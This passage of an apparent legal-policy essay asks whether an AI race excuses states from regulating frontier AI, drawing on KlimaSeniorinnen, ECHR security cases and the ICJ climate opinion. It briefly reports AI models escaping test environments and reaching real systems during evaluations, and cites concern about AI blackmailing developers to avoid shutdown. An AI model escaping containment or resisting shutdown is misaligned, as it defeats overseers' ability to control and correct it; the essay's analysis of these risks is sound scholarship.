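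Peter Haigh wrote in the British NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. But experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), and software makers were fixing flaws at record rates. The evidence that frontier AI confers cyber power is therefore stronger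 than the evidence that anyone has yet used it to do great harm.

Four days after the British result, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to newer standards, based on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027.

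This is close to ideal evidence for the race argument. The weaknesses had always existed, and whoever found them first could repair or exploit them. A hostile state that found them first might have read other countries' secrets unnoticed. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies profit from building these models, so their opinion deserves somewhat less weight, but finding a flaw before an enemy does is clearly valuable whatever they say.

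The discovery gives less support to weak regulation, however. The researchers made it while testing models before release, which many proposed laws would require. A law that made companies look for dangerous abilities and report them to the government would not have delayed the discovery, although a law that stopped them from training the models would have.

The same abilities are also a danger at home. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems while their developers or outside testers were evaluating their hacking skills. As frontier AI becomes more powerful, it becomes more dangerous for a state to fall behind a rival or to fail to control its own companies. Evidence that AI is powerful cannot by itself show which danger is larger.

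### How much strict rules slow a state

The third step groups all strict rules together, although some would delay a company far longer than others. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, only days before OpenAI launched it. A legal requirement to undergo a test like that might delay a company by a few days. A full set of tests would take longer, and a company that failed one might need months to fix the problem. A long pause in training could use up an entire lead. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against compulsory testing.

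A rule's effect on competition also depends on which companies it covers. Rules on training can put companies within a state's reach at a disadvantage because they bind only those companies, while rules on selling models can cover foreign and domestic products alike. Yet the American government has handicapped its own companies even in the home market. As the Center for American Progress points out, it restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, from its unpublished framework for frontier AI. A government worried about relative power could remove that handicap by covering the Chinese models too.

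The third step hardly works in its usual form for Britain, which builds few frontier models. British ministers would have to show that British rules would slow American laboratories, or that British defenders would lose access to American models, the fear Jonathan Reynolds expressed.

### The decisive strategic advantage thesis

Most technological leads are temporary, so losing a few months usually does little harm. People who think a short delay in AI could be catastrophic rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for a technological and general superiority large enough to allow "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that people who favour racing rarely use the term but mean much the same thing.

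*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how one state might come to dominate all others. In this scenario, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the state with the best systems improves them fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. It then uses them to develop weapons, which could include cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear deterrence useless. It could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down every other AI programme.

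Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to popularise the thesis in 2024 when he wrote that a lead of only months could be decisive. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have compared a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they propose that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking such a monopoly. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities.

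Mateusz separates four propositions that people often confuse. A decisive AI may be possible, it may be good for the United States to have it first, the United States may be able to build it soon, and racing to build it may be the best policy even after rivals react. Only the last would justify accepting danger for the sake of speed. A state can finish a race with more power over its rival and still end up worse off, just as both sides of a nuclear arms race can end up less safe.

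There are good reasons to doubt that any country could get such an advantage. The United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a system which could overwhelm a country with today's AI might not overwhelm one whose AI is only slightly behind. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce an ever-growing gap, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity. They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has.

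A race for such an advantage could also provoke an attack, so a government that considers the danger of losing has to consider this danger too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that if foreign governments expected the United States to use superior AI to destroy their countries' independence, they might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Rendall and his co-authors think governments are likely to dismiss the prospect as science fiction for now, but could change their minds if they saw a rival's systems rapidly improving themselves.

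The thesis also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built, as Amadori and colleagues observe. This weakness is more awkward for the defence, because loss of control is one of the main dangers that the race argument is supposed to outweigh. If a country wins by skimping on safety and then loses control of the system, it has gained no advantage over anyone. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely should therefore put a low value on winning. The thesis makes most sense for people who fear misuse and accidents but trust engineers to keep control.

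The security argument can also rest on a smaller threat than world domination. A hostile state could use better models to shut down hospitals or steal military plans even if it couldn't conquer anyone. This version is easier to defend in court because the danger is closer to what officials can already observe. But the harm from falling behind is also smaller, and may not outweigh the danger that strict rules would remove.

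### How the argument gets past the own-share rule

Paragraphs 442 and 444 of *KlimaSeniorinnen* would affect the argument differently. Under the own-share rule in paragraph 442, a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to the responsibility of others. A minister who says "China will build it anyway" is doing something very similar. But the claim that "this law would expose our people to attack" concerns the law's effect on the state's own people, and it could be true even if China had no legal duty to anyone.

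Taken literally, the own-share rule would stop a government from considering how a rival might respond, so the security claim would fail along with the others. But that reading would extend the rule well beyond the climate treaties on which the Court based it.

The real-prospect test in paragraph 444, which is whether reasonable measures could have mitigated the harm, is more favourable to the government. The drop-in-the-ocean argument failed this test because a small reduction in harm is still a reduction. But if an AI law would increase the total danger, it would not mitigate the harm overall, and a state could hardly violate people's rights by declining to pass a law that would make them less safe.

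The difficulty is deciding what "the harm" refers to. Suppose a criminal uses a poorly safeguarded model to shut down a hospital and a patient dies. The patient's family complains that the state never required the company to install safeguards. Such a requirement would have had a real prospect of preventing this death, whatever it did to the balance of power with China. In *O'Keeffe* and *Bljakaj*, which the Court cited in support of the test, the judges looked at the particular harm the applicants had suffered. On that approach the family would meet the test, and the government would have to argue instead, on security grounds, that the safeguards were not a reasonable measure or would impose a disproportionate burden. Paragraph 438 offers some support for this, because the Court accepted there that what a state must do can depend on how heavy the burden would be.

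A 1978 decision on vaccines suggests that Strasbourg can weigh one danger to life against another. In *Association X v. the United Kingdom*, British parents complained after vaccination had killed or seriously injured their children. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the Court, rejected the complaint. It accepted that a vaccination scheme meant to protect the population from disease could cause a small number of deaths, but it also looked at whether the authorities had taken proper steps to supervise the scheme and keep it safe. The decision supports a government that accepts some risk from AI to reduce a greater one, but is much less useful if that government has no proper system for supervising AI.

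It seems better to read security into the word "reasonable". This keeps the test focused on the person who was harmed but still lets a court reject a measure that would cause more deaths than it prevented. On either reading, the government wins only if the particular measure would have that effect, so a forecast that China might benefit from a long pause does not justify denying a family basic safeguards.

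### Does climate policy have a security externality?

The security externality is the danger added by the shift in power when a state restrains itself. It can also be negative, since restraint might reassure a rival and make conflict less likely. If climate policy has similar effects, AI is less exceptional than governments suggest, because the Court insisted on emissions cuts despite those effects.

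Climate policy affects relative power. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no timetable for developing countries. The senators partly feared carbon leakage, in which strict rules in one country move production and its emissions to another. A country that loses its steelworks and chemical plants also becomes less able to arm itself. Clean energy creates a similar problem, because China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. AI therefore differs from climate only in degree when it comes to relative power. Closing a steelworks could lead to deaths only through a long and uncertain chain of events, whereas a hostile state could use a better model to attack a power grid almost at once.

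Coercion is a more mixed case. The owner of an AI model can choose a target, whereas carbon dioxide spreads around the world and warms the emitter's own country too. But states can use energy for coercion, as Russia did when it cut most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022. Germany responded partly by bringing coal plants back into use, so security did compete with climate policy for a while. In the longer run, climate policy helped security, because countries that burned less gas had less to fear from Russia. Some AI rules might also make a state safer from its rivals, but those who make the race argument seldom consider them.

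If the decisive strategic advantage thesis is right, the clearest difference between AI and climate policy is that a state that falls behind in AI cannot catch up. A government that regrets a climate law can repeal it and rebuild the lost industry, even if that is slow and expensive. The climate does have thresholds, such as the point at which an ice sheet can no longer recover, but no country gains an advantage by crossing one first. Without the thesis, a lead in AI looks more like a lead in aircraft or computer chips, which countries have gained and lost without anyone taking over the world, and the difference from climate policy is only one of degree.

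Another, simpler difference between carbon emissions and AI doesn't depend on superintelligence. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Carbon leakage can therefore cancel the benefit of a cut, but it makes matters worse only in unusual cases, such as when production moves to much dirtier factories. The danger from an AI system, by contrast, depends partly on who controls it, so a state that stops developing AI could leave its people less safe even if its rival merely carries on as before. The Court could reasonably assume that cutting emissions helps, but it cannot assume this about every restriction on AI.

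### Protecting the lead while regulating

The European Union responded to carbon leakage by keeping its carbon price and adopting a charge on the carbon in certain imports, which applies from 2026. An obvious objection to the race argument is that states could treat AI in the same way. They could slow a rival by restricting its access to advanced chips. They could also protect their own models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Once they had a lead, they could use some of it for safety work.

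Anthropic, at least, sees no contradiction between protecting a lead and slowing down. In May 2026, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, it urged the government to tighten limits on Chinese access to computing power and to disrupt distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic argued that democracies could build a commanding lead if the government did both and sped up their use of AI. By September Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

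This objection matters in law because a court can consider all the measures a state could reasonably take together. If chip controls and better security would prevent most of a rival's gain, the government shouldn't count that gain as a harm caused by regulating.

Those who favour racing can reply that the protection is incomplete. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, think current cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing models. Most states also have few controls available. Britain has no control over the chip supply comparable to America's. The Netherlands does, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

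Controls can also provoke a rival. If Beijing concludes that Washington wants permanent dominance, it may put more effort into AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who regard both Amodei's call for a slowdown and the opposition to it as attempts to contain China. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence" in its case for controls and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

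These are good reasons not to rely on a permanent lead. But if a rival can steal or copy a model soon after it appears, racing will not preserve a lead for long either. Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that fast progress by the leader often helps its competitors catch up. The reply therefore works only if controls cannot protect a lead but the lead still lasts long enough to be useful. That could well be true in some areas. In cryptography, even a few months' warning can give defenders time to replace a weak system before an enemy learns how to break it.

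The possibility of theft also supports security rules for AI companies. A company would suffer only part of the harm if a foreign military stole its models, so it is likely to spend too little on security unless the law makes it spend more. Security rules might slow its engineers a little, but Hegseth's case for speed gives a government no reason to do without them, since a rival that stole a model would get the benefit of that speed while doing almost none of the work.

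## The case that each state must regulate whatever its rivals do

*KlimaSeniorinnen* was a climate case, so anyone who uses the judgment against the race argument has to show that states have a duty to regulate frontier AI, and that this duty still applies when their rivals do nothing.

### A duty to act before the danger is certain

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a detailed case for such a duty. The three law professors consider only the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that international law already obliges every state to regulate against this risk, although no treaty mentions it.

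Their argument starts from the precautionary principle. Under the version that states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A diplomat from Vanuatu had made the same point during the climate negotiations a year earlier, when the science was less settled: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The principle began in environmental law, and treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety later extended it to human health. Druzin and his co-authors infer that it now covers any grave but uncertain threat to humanity. It is meant for disagreements like the one among experts over whether AI could cause extinction.

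They then connect precaution to the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to act against foreseeable threats to life, and says a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg court cited the precautionary principle when it held that Romania had failed to assess the risks of a gold mine properly and to inform people living nearby. Other judgments require states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, including private ones. Together, the authors argue, these rules oblige states to assess the danger from AI and to legislate against it. They leave open what the legislation should contain.

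Some of these steps are weaker than others. As the authors acknowledge, lawyers still dispute whether precaution applies outside environmental law and whether it requires regulation or merely permits it. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach only for environmental threats. The authors cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, the committee considered the claim that rising seas would make some Torres Strait islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

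The article discusses rival states only in its introduction, where it describes an arms race in which nobody can "unilaterally apply the brakes" and concludes that the world needs shared rules. It doesn't address whether a government could plead the race as a defence. It comes closest when it says that national defence is a legitimate aim but could never justify bringing about human extinction. That is surely right, but it doesn't answer someone like Pete Hegseth, who compares the risk of moving fast with the risk of moving slowly. If a rival would create the same danger anyway, a state's refusal to create it isn't enough to prevent extinction.

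Precaution can also support both sides of this comparison. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every option carries some uncertain danger. A government could say it is racing as a precaution against a hostile state gaining superintelligence. Druzin and his co-authors point out that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but this doesn't help a government choose between two such catastrophes. Their argument is therefore a good reason to reject "we don't yet know that AI is dangerous" as an excuse for doing nothing, but a much weaker reason to reject "China will build it anyway".

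### What carries over from the climate judgment

The own-share rule, under which a state's duty depends on its own capabilities and not on what others do, is the hardest part of *KlimaSeniorinnen* to apply to AI. The Strasbourg court inferred the rule from the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the climate treaties. No AI treaty contains that principle. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the closest to a general treaty. It requires its parties to consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but it does not divide a common task among them.

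States have no common target for AI either. Darian Pavli, one of the judges in the Swiss case, explains in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that the temperature limits imply a global carbon budget, and that unless countries convert it into national budgets "the carbon math would simply break down". Nobody can calculate how much frontier AI the world can safely build, so there is no total to divide among states. The climate goals also let the Court ask for something close to a specific result, namely that each state should in principle reach net zero emissions within about three decades. Without an agreed goal for AI, a court could ask only for reasonable effort.

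Part of the own-share rule may have a wider legal basis. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that differentiated responsibilities guide the interpretation of environmental law even outside the treaties that mention them, although they create no new obligations. It also treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in how much care it must take, and quoted the International Law Commission's view that more is expected of a state with a developed economy and strong institutions. One could reasonably apply this to AI and expect more of the United States than of Moldova.

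The opinion offers less support for the other part of the rule, that a state's duty doesn't depend on what others do. According to the opinion, states must "take account of the situation of other States" when they interpret and fulfil their duty to prevent harm. The judges meant this as a reason to cooperate, and it would be implausible to read it as an excuse for inaction. Still, it is hard to derive from it a rule that ignores rivals altogether.

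The law on several responsible states is easier to apply to AI, because it does not depend on the climate treaties. The International Court of Justice confirmed that an injured state can pursue each responsible state separately. Tigre, Martini and colleagues note that it also dismissed an argument based on the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. In that case, the Court had refused to decide a dispute because it would first have had to judge a state that was not taking part. So the United States could not defeat a claim merely by saying that China was also at fault, but the claimant would first have to show that the United States had a duty and broke it.

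The real-prospect test, which is whether reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm, doesn't depend on the climate treaties either. It suits AI better than climate in one respect. Swiss emissions cuts have almost no effect on Swiss summers unless other countries cut too. But if Britain required proper testing of the AI models its hospitals use, that would protect British patients even if no other country did the same.

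A leading developer has an even weaker claim to be a drop in the ocean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies in the world each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If four of the companies are in one country, and its rules halve the chance that each of them causes a disaster, the total falls to

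1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.9) ≈ 27%

The United States could pass a law that covered Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It could still argue that the fifth company would take more risks in response, but that is a claim about substitution, which the size of America's share does not support.

Even if this reasoning applied to AI, it would not entitle anyone to a pause in AI development. Pavli points out that in *Fliegenschnee*, an Austrian climate case, the Strasbourg court found no right to a particular measure such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. Someone bringing an AI case would do better to challenge the absence of any binding rules than to demand a specific rule.

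### The duty to prevent harm in other countries

Customary international law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, applies to more states than the European Convention does. The 2025 opinion isn't binding in itself, but the customary duties it describes apply to all states, including those outside the climate treaties.

Each state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing such harm in other countries. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must make a proper effort but need not succeed. It must pass suitable rules for both public bodies and private companies, and enforce them. If it doesn't, it is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even without proof that the companies were acting on its behalf.

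The International Court of Justice held that the duty can arise from the combined effect of many states' activities, even when it is difficult to identify any one state's share. An activity that would be insignificant on its own can also count. The judges rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm across a border, and not a global problem with many causes. The drop-in-the-ocean argument therefore fails in customary law as well.

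The judges also found that a state can break the duty without causing any damage. The Court's earlier cases had seemed to suggest otherwise, according to the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée, who welcomes the clarification because the whole purpose of the rule is prevention. Compensation still requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful conduct and the injury, and the opinion leaves such questions to individual cases, according to a commentary published by Columbia Law School. If the same duty applied to AI, other countries could complain about a breach before it led to a catastrophe.

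They also would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely, because under the opinion the seriousness of a possible harm counts along with its probability. A month later the Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on harm to areas outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. The resolution defines risk to include "a low probability of disastrous impacts", which is how many experts would describe the danger of extinction from AI.

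But all of this concerns the environment, and a cyberattack on a hospital is not environmental harm. The case for extending the duty to AI rests partly on the duty's origins. The judges traced it to the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the victims were sailors on British warships that struck mines off Albania. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm likewise protect people and property as well as the environment, but only from the physical consequences of an activity. Costa Rica has stated that the duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm people cause through information technology.

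Other states are less willing to extend the duty. States have disagreed for years about whether a government must stop hackers from using its territory to attack other countries. Estonia, Finland and France are among those that consider this binding, while the United States and Britain have said there is too little state practice to establish an obligation. Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that a patchwork of older duties already applies online, and they criticise the tendency to assume that states have no duty of care there unless they have agreed on a special rule for cyberspace.

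The same approach seems sensible for AI. If a model helped someone to start an epidemic or black out a neighbouring country, the harm would be physical, and it would be odd if a law that protects that country's rivers did not also protect its people. The argument is weaker for non-physical harm such as disinformation. Enforcement would be difficult for both kinds of harm, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

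The race argument is usually about a state's own population, but the customary duty also concerns people in other countries. An American government might accept a risk of losing control of AI in order to protect Americans from China. People in Kenya would bear some of that risk without having any say in the decision. The American government could reply, perhaps rightly, that Kenyans would be worse off if China led, but it would then be deciding for Kenya which danger to prefer. In environmental cases, due diligence can require a state to notify and consult the countries that its activities put at risk, but companies and governments in an AI race have strong reasons to keep their work secret.

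### What states have accepted about the danger

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened had challenged the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the Strasbourg court did not have to settle any great scientific dispute. In paragraph 436 it took as fact that climate change seriously threatens human rights now and in the future, that states know this and can take effective measures, that the risks would be lower if warming stayed within 1.5°C, and that the world's current efforts are not enough. A court hearing an AI case would have less agreement to rely on.

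Many governments have acknowledged the threat. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two months earlier Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Druzin and his co-authors recount. Britain would therefore struggle to argue before the European Court of Human Rights that it was unaware of the risk.

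In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he called on countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification, so that governments would not have to rely on companies' reports about themselves. He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful". Two months earlier OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

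Türk's statement is good evidence that governments have received a warning, but weaker evidence that they agree with it. He speaks for his office, not for the UN's members, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind them. A campaign by more than 200 public figures had asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so when Türk spoke, four months before that deadline.

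The scientific reports on AI do not yet give a court the support that the climate panel's findings gave in KlimaSeniorinnen. The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant ways. In July, according to The Next Web, the UN's scientific panel on AI found in a preliminary report that AI's capabilities were outpacing the understanding needed to govern it. That finding supports the claim that the danger is real, but it also makes it harder to say, as the Court said of climate change, that states can deal with the problem effectively.

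How far paragraph 436 applies to AI therefore depends on which danger a court is considering. The parallel with climate change is fairly close for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that frontier models can break into simulated company networks that nobody is actively defending, and governments know of useful precautions, such as testing models before release and requiring safeguards against misuse. Most governments, however, have accepted only that loss of control could happen. They don't agree on how likely it is, and President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. Nobody has a reliable method for controlling a system much more intelligent than its makers. A government could still forbid companies to build such a system, but the race argument is strongest against that kind of measure.

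A government must still act when it is uncertain about the risk of losing control of AI. The International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A poor assessment was one reason Romania lost in *Tătar*. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Strasbourg court examined how thoroughly Norway had assessed the climate effects of oil and gas exploration. It found no violation, but the case shows that judges can check whether a government has studied a danger without themselves deciding how large it is. For AI, the equivalent would be independent testing before release and a legal duty to report serious incidents, which a government has even more reason to require if it says the danger is too uncertain to regulate.

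### If every state may cite its rivals

If a state could regulate frontier AI weakly whenever a capable rival did the same, the United States and China could each cite the other's weak rules to justify its own. Each excuse would keep the other valid. No state would owe its people any protection from the most dangerous systems, even though every state accepts that they are dangerous. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the defence that a country's share of global emissions is too small to matter, partly because every state could use such a defence to avoid responsibility. The problem is worse with AI, because more powerful systems give each state more reason to race and also pose more danger to everyone.

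Another reason to reject such an excuse is that one state's breach of human rights law doesn't release other states from their duties. In an ordinary trade treaty, one country lowers its tariffs because another does, and may raise them again if the other cheats. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Strasbourg court said that the Convention, by contrast, contains "more than mere reciprocal engagements" between states. Britain owes its duty to protect life to the people in Britain, so China's failure to protect people in China doesn't cancel it, any more than torture in one country permits torture in another.

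Those who favour racing can reply that this shows only the need for a treaty. Everyone might be safer if all states restrained themselves, but it doesn't follow that one state should do so alone. Take two states and some invented amounts of danger to the people of each:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 10 | 40 |
| **State races** | 5 | 30 |

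The state's people are safer if it races, whatever its rival does. If both states reason this way, both end up with 30 when they could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Druzin and his co-authors describe the AI race. A state can escape it by making an agreement that changes what its rival does, but not by choosing 40 over 30. The International Court of Justice made a similar point about the environment, warning that uncoordinated efforts by individual states "may not lead to a meaningful result".

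This reply is partly right, since a harmful measure doesn't become protective just because a duty isn't reciprocal. If restraint would really raise the danger to a state's people from 30 to 40, a duty to protect them can hardly require it.

But the 40 in the table is an assumption. If a state that restrains itself alone faces a danger of 25, perhaps because its own companies were the most likely source of a disaster, it should restrain itself even while its rival races. Whether the true figure is above or below 30 depends on how much danger the rival would put back and on the security externality, which is the added danger from the shift in power. The reply works only if the answers to these factual questions favour racing, so it can't be used to avoid them.

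Even a real prisoner's dilemma excuses a state only from measures that would put it at a disadvantage. It gives the United States no reason to let companies guard their models badly or hide serious incidents from the government. The symmetry argument is therefore a strong objection to using the race argument as a general excuse for weak regulation, but a weaker objection to using it against a particular measure, such as a long pause in training.

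The lack of a treaty is also an awkward excuse for a government that doesn't want one. The International Court of Justice held that states must take individual measures as well as cooperate, and that their customary duties apply whether or not they have joined the relevant treaties. President Trump has said that he does not want to govern AI jointly with Xi Jinping. While he refuses a joint agreement, he can't easily claim that America can regulate safely only under one.

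Britain can't rely on the table. It has no lead in frontier AI, so a British law requiring independent testing before release would not hand one to China. Jonathan Reynolds feared that American companies might withhold their models, but Britain could try to settle that dispute with the companies whatever China did.

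## The case that a race changes what a state owes and must be proved

A court could hold that a race never cancels a state's duty to protect life but does affect which measures are reasonable, and that a government relying on the race must prove its claim. Existing law allows this. The real-prospect test covers only reasonable measures, and the *Osman* rule against disproportionate burdens lets a government argue that a measure would be too burdensome. Neither rule requires judges to accept the government's account of that burden without evidence.

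The best guide to how far judges would trust a state's claims about an AI race is how the European Court of Human Rights has treated security claims about terrorism, deportation and the armed forces.

### Decisions in a crisis and rules made in advance

On 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and wired it with explosives. Three days later, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. They killed the hostage-takers and freed most of the hostages, but more than 120 died, mainly from the gas.

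In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court judged different parts of this operation by different standards. It found that the decision to use gas and storm the theatre did not violate Article 2. Officials had acted under great time pressure, with little control over events, and on technical matters that judges were poorly placed to assess. The Court therefore gave them a margin of appreciation, even though some of their choices looked doubtful in hindsight. It examined the rescue more closely, because the authorities had more control over that stage and more time to plan it. It found that the rescue did violate Article 2, because the evacuation had begun late, the emergency services had shared too little information, and the medical teams at the theatre lacked equipment.

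The Court also found that Russia had failed to investigate the deaths properly. The officials who managed the crisis had destroyed all their working papers. Some of the papers might have contained real secrets, such as the composition of the gas, but the judges did not accept this as a reason to destroy all of them.

Writing an AI law is more like planning the rescue than ordering the assault. Britain, the United States and China acknowledged the danger in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, and have since had time to take advice and correct mistakes. A minister might deserve wide latitude for a sudden decision, such as whether to restrict a model that has just found a flaw in the encryption banks use. But a government that declines for years to require testing isn't acting under that kind of pressure, even if its politicians call AI a race.

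*Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), on the Beslan school siege, shows where this latitude ends. The Court accepted that the security forces were justified in using lethal force once explosions and shooting had begun inside the school. But it did not consider it absolutely necessary to fire tank guns, grenade launchers and flamethrowers at a building full of hostages. It also criticised Russia's anti-terrorism law, which set out no adequate principles for limiting force and gave officials wide immunity for the harm they caused. So the latitude officials have in an emergency doesn't excuse legislators who failed to write proper rules beforehand.

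### Secrets, forecasts and the word "security"

A government's best evidence about a rival's AI may come from spies, and the government may be unable to publish it. The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this problem since *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), in which Britain wanted to deport a Sikh separatist to India on security grounds. The Court held that a government can't escape effective control by its own courts just by saying that national security is at stake. Judges can examine secret evidence while protecting its sources. Britain responded by creating a special tribunal, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who may not see it.

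In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Court explained when relying on secret evidence is fair. Britain had detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, partly on such evidence. A special advocate could help them only if they knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions, and for four of the men the public allegations were too vague. Those men had lost their liberty, so they had a stronger claim to see the evidence than someone challenging an AI law would have. Still, a government could usually publish the gist of its argument, such as that a particular rule would delay defensive work by six months, without revealing how it knows what China is doing.

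The Court has also dealt with governments that withheld evidence from it. *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013) concerned the Soviet murder of more than 20,000 Polish prisoners in 1940. Russia refused to give the Court its classified decision to close the investigation. The judges admitted that they were not well equipped to challenge a state's claim that national security was involved. But they expected an independent body in the country to have reviewed the reasons for secrecy, and the Russian courts had accepted those reasons without real scrutiny. The Court found that Russia had broken its duty to cooperate. A government that wants the Court to accept its secrecy should therefore let its own judges examine the secret material first.

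The race argument is also a forecast about military strength, and the Court has tested such a forecast before. Britain discharged Jeanette Smith and Graeme Grady from the Royal Air Force in 1994 because they were gay. The defence ministry predicted that admitting gay people would harm morale and fighting power, and supported this with a survey of service personnel. In *Smith and Grady v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the Court accepted that Britain could legitimately protect the effectiveness of its forces. It still found a violation of Article 8, partly because of a "lack of concrete evidence" for the predicted damage. Britain lifted the ban in January 2000, and the ministry later found no such damage.

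This precedent only partly helps people who challenge the race argument. The case involved an especially intimate part of private life, so the Court demanded particularly strong reasons. Other European armies already admitted gay people, which made the forecast in that case easier to check. Nobody has yet seen a country gain a decisive advantage from AI, so a court could fairly accept less direct evidence that this will happen, but it should still expect more than a survey of people who already believe it.

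The Court also limits what counts as national security. In *C.G. and Others v. Bulgaria* (2008), Bulgaria had expelled a Turkish man as a threat to national security, although the only factual ground was that he had allegedly dealt in drugs. The Court held that this stretched national security beyond its natural meaning. A minister who fears that Chinese companies will win customers from British ones has a commercial argument. It deserves some weight under Article 8, but the fact that the product is AI doesn't make it a security argument.

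### Suspending rights in an emergency

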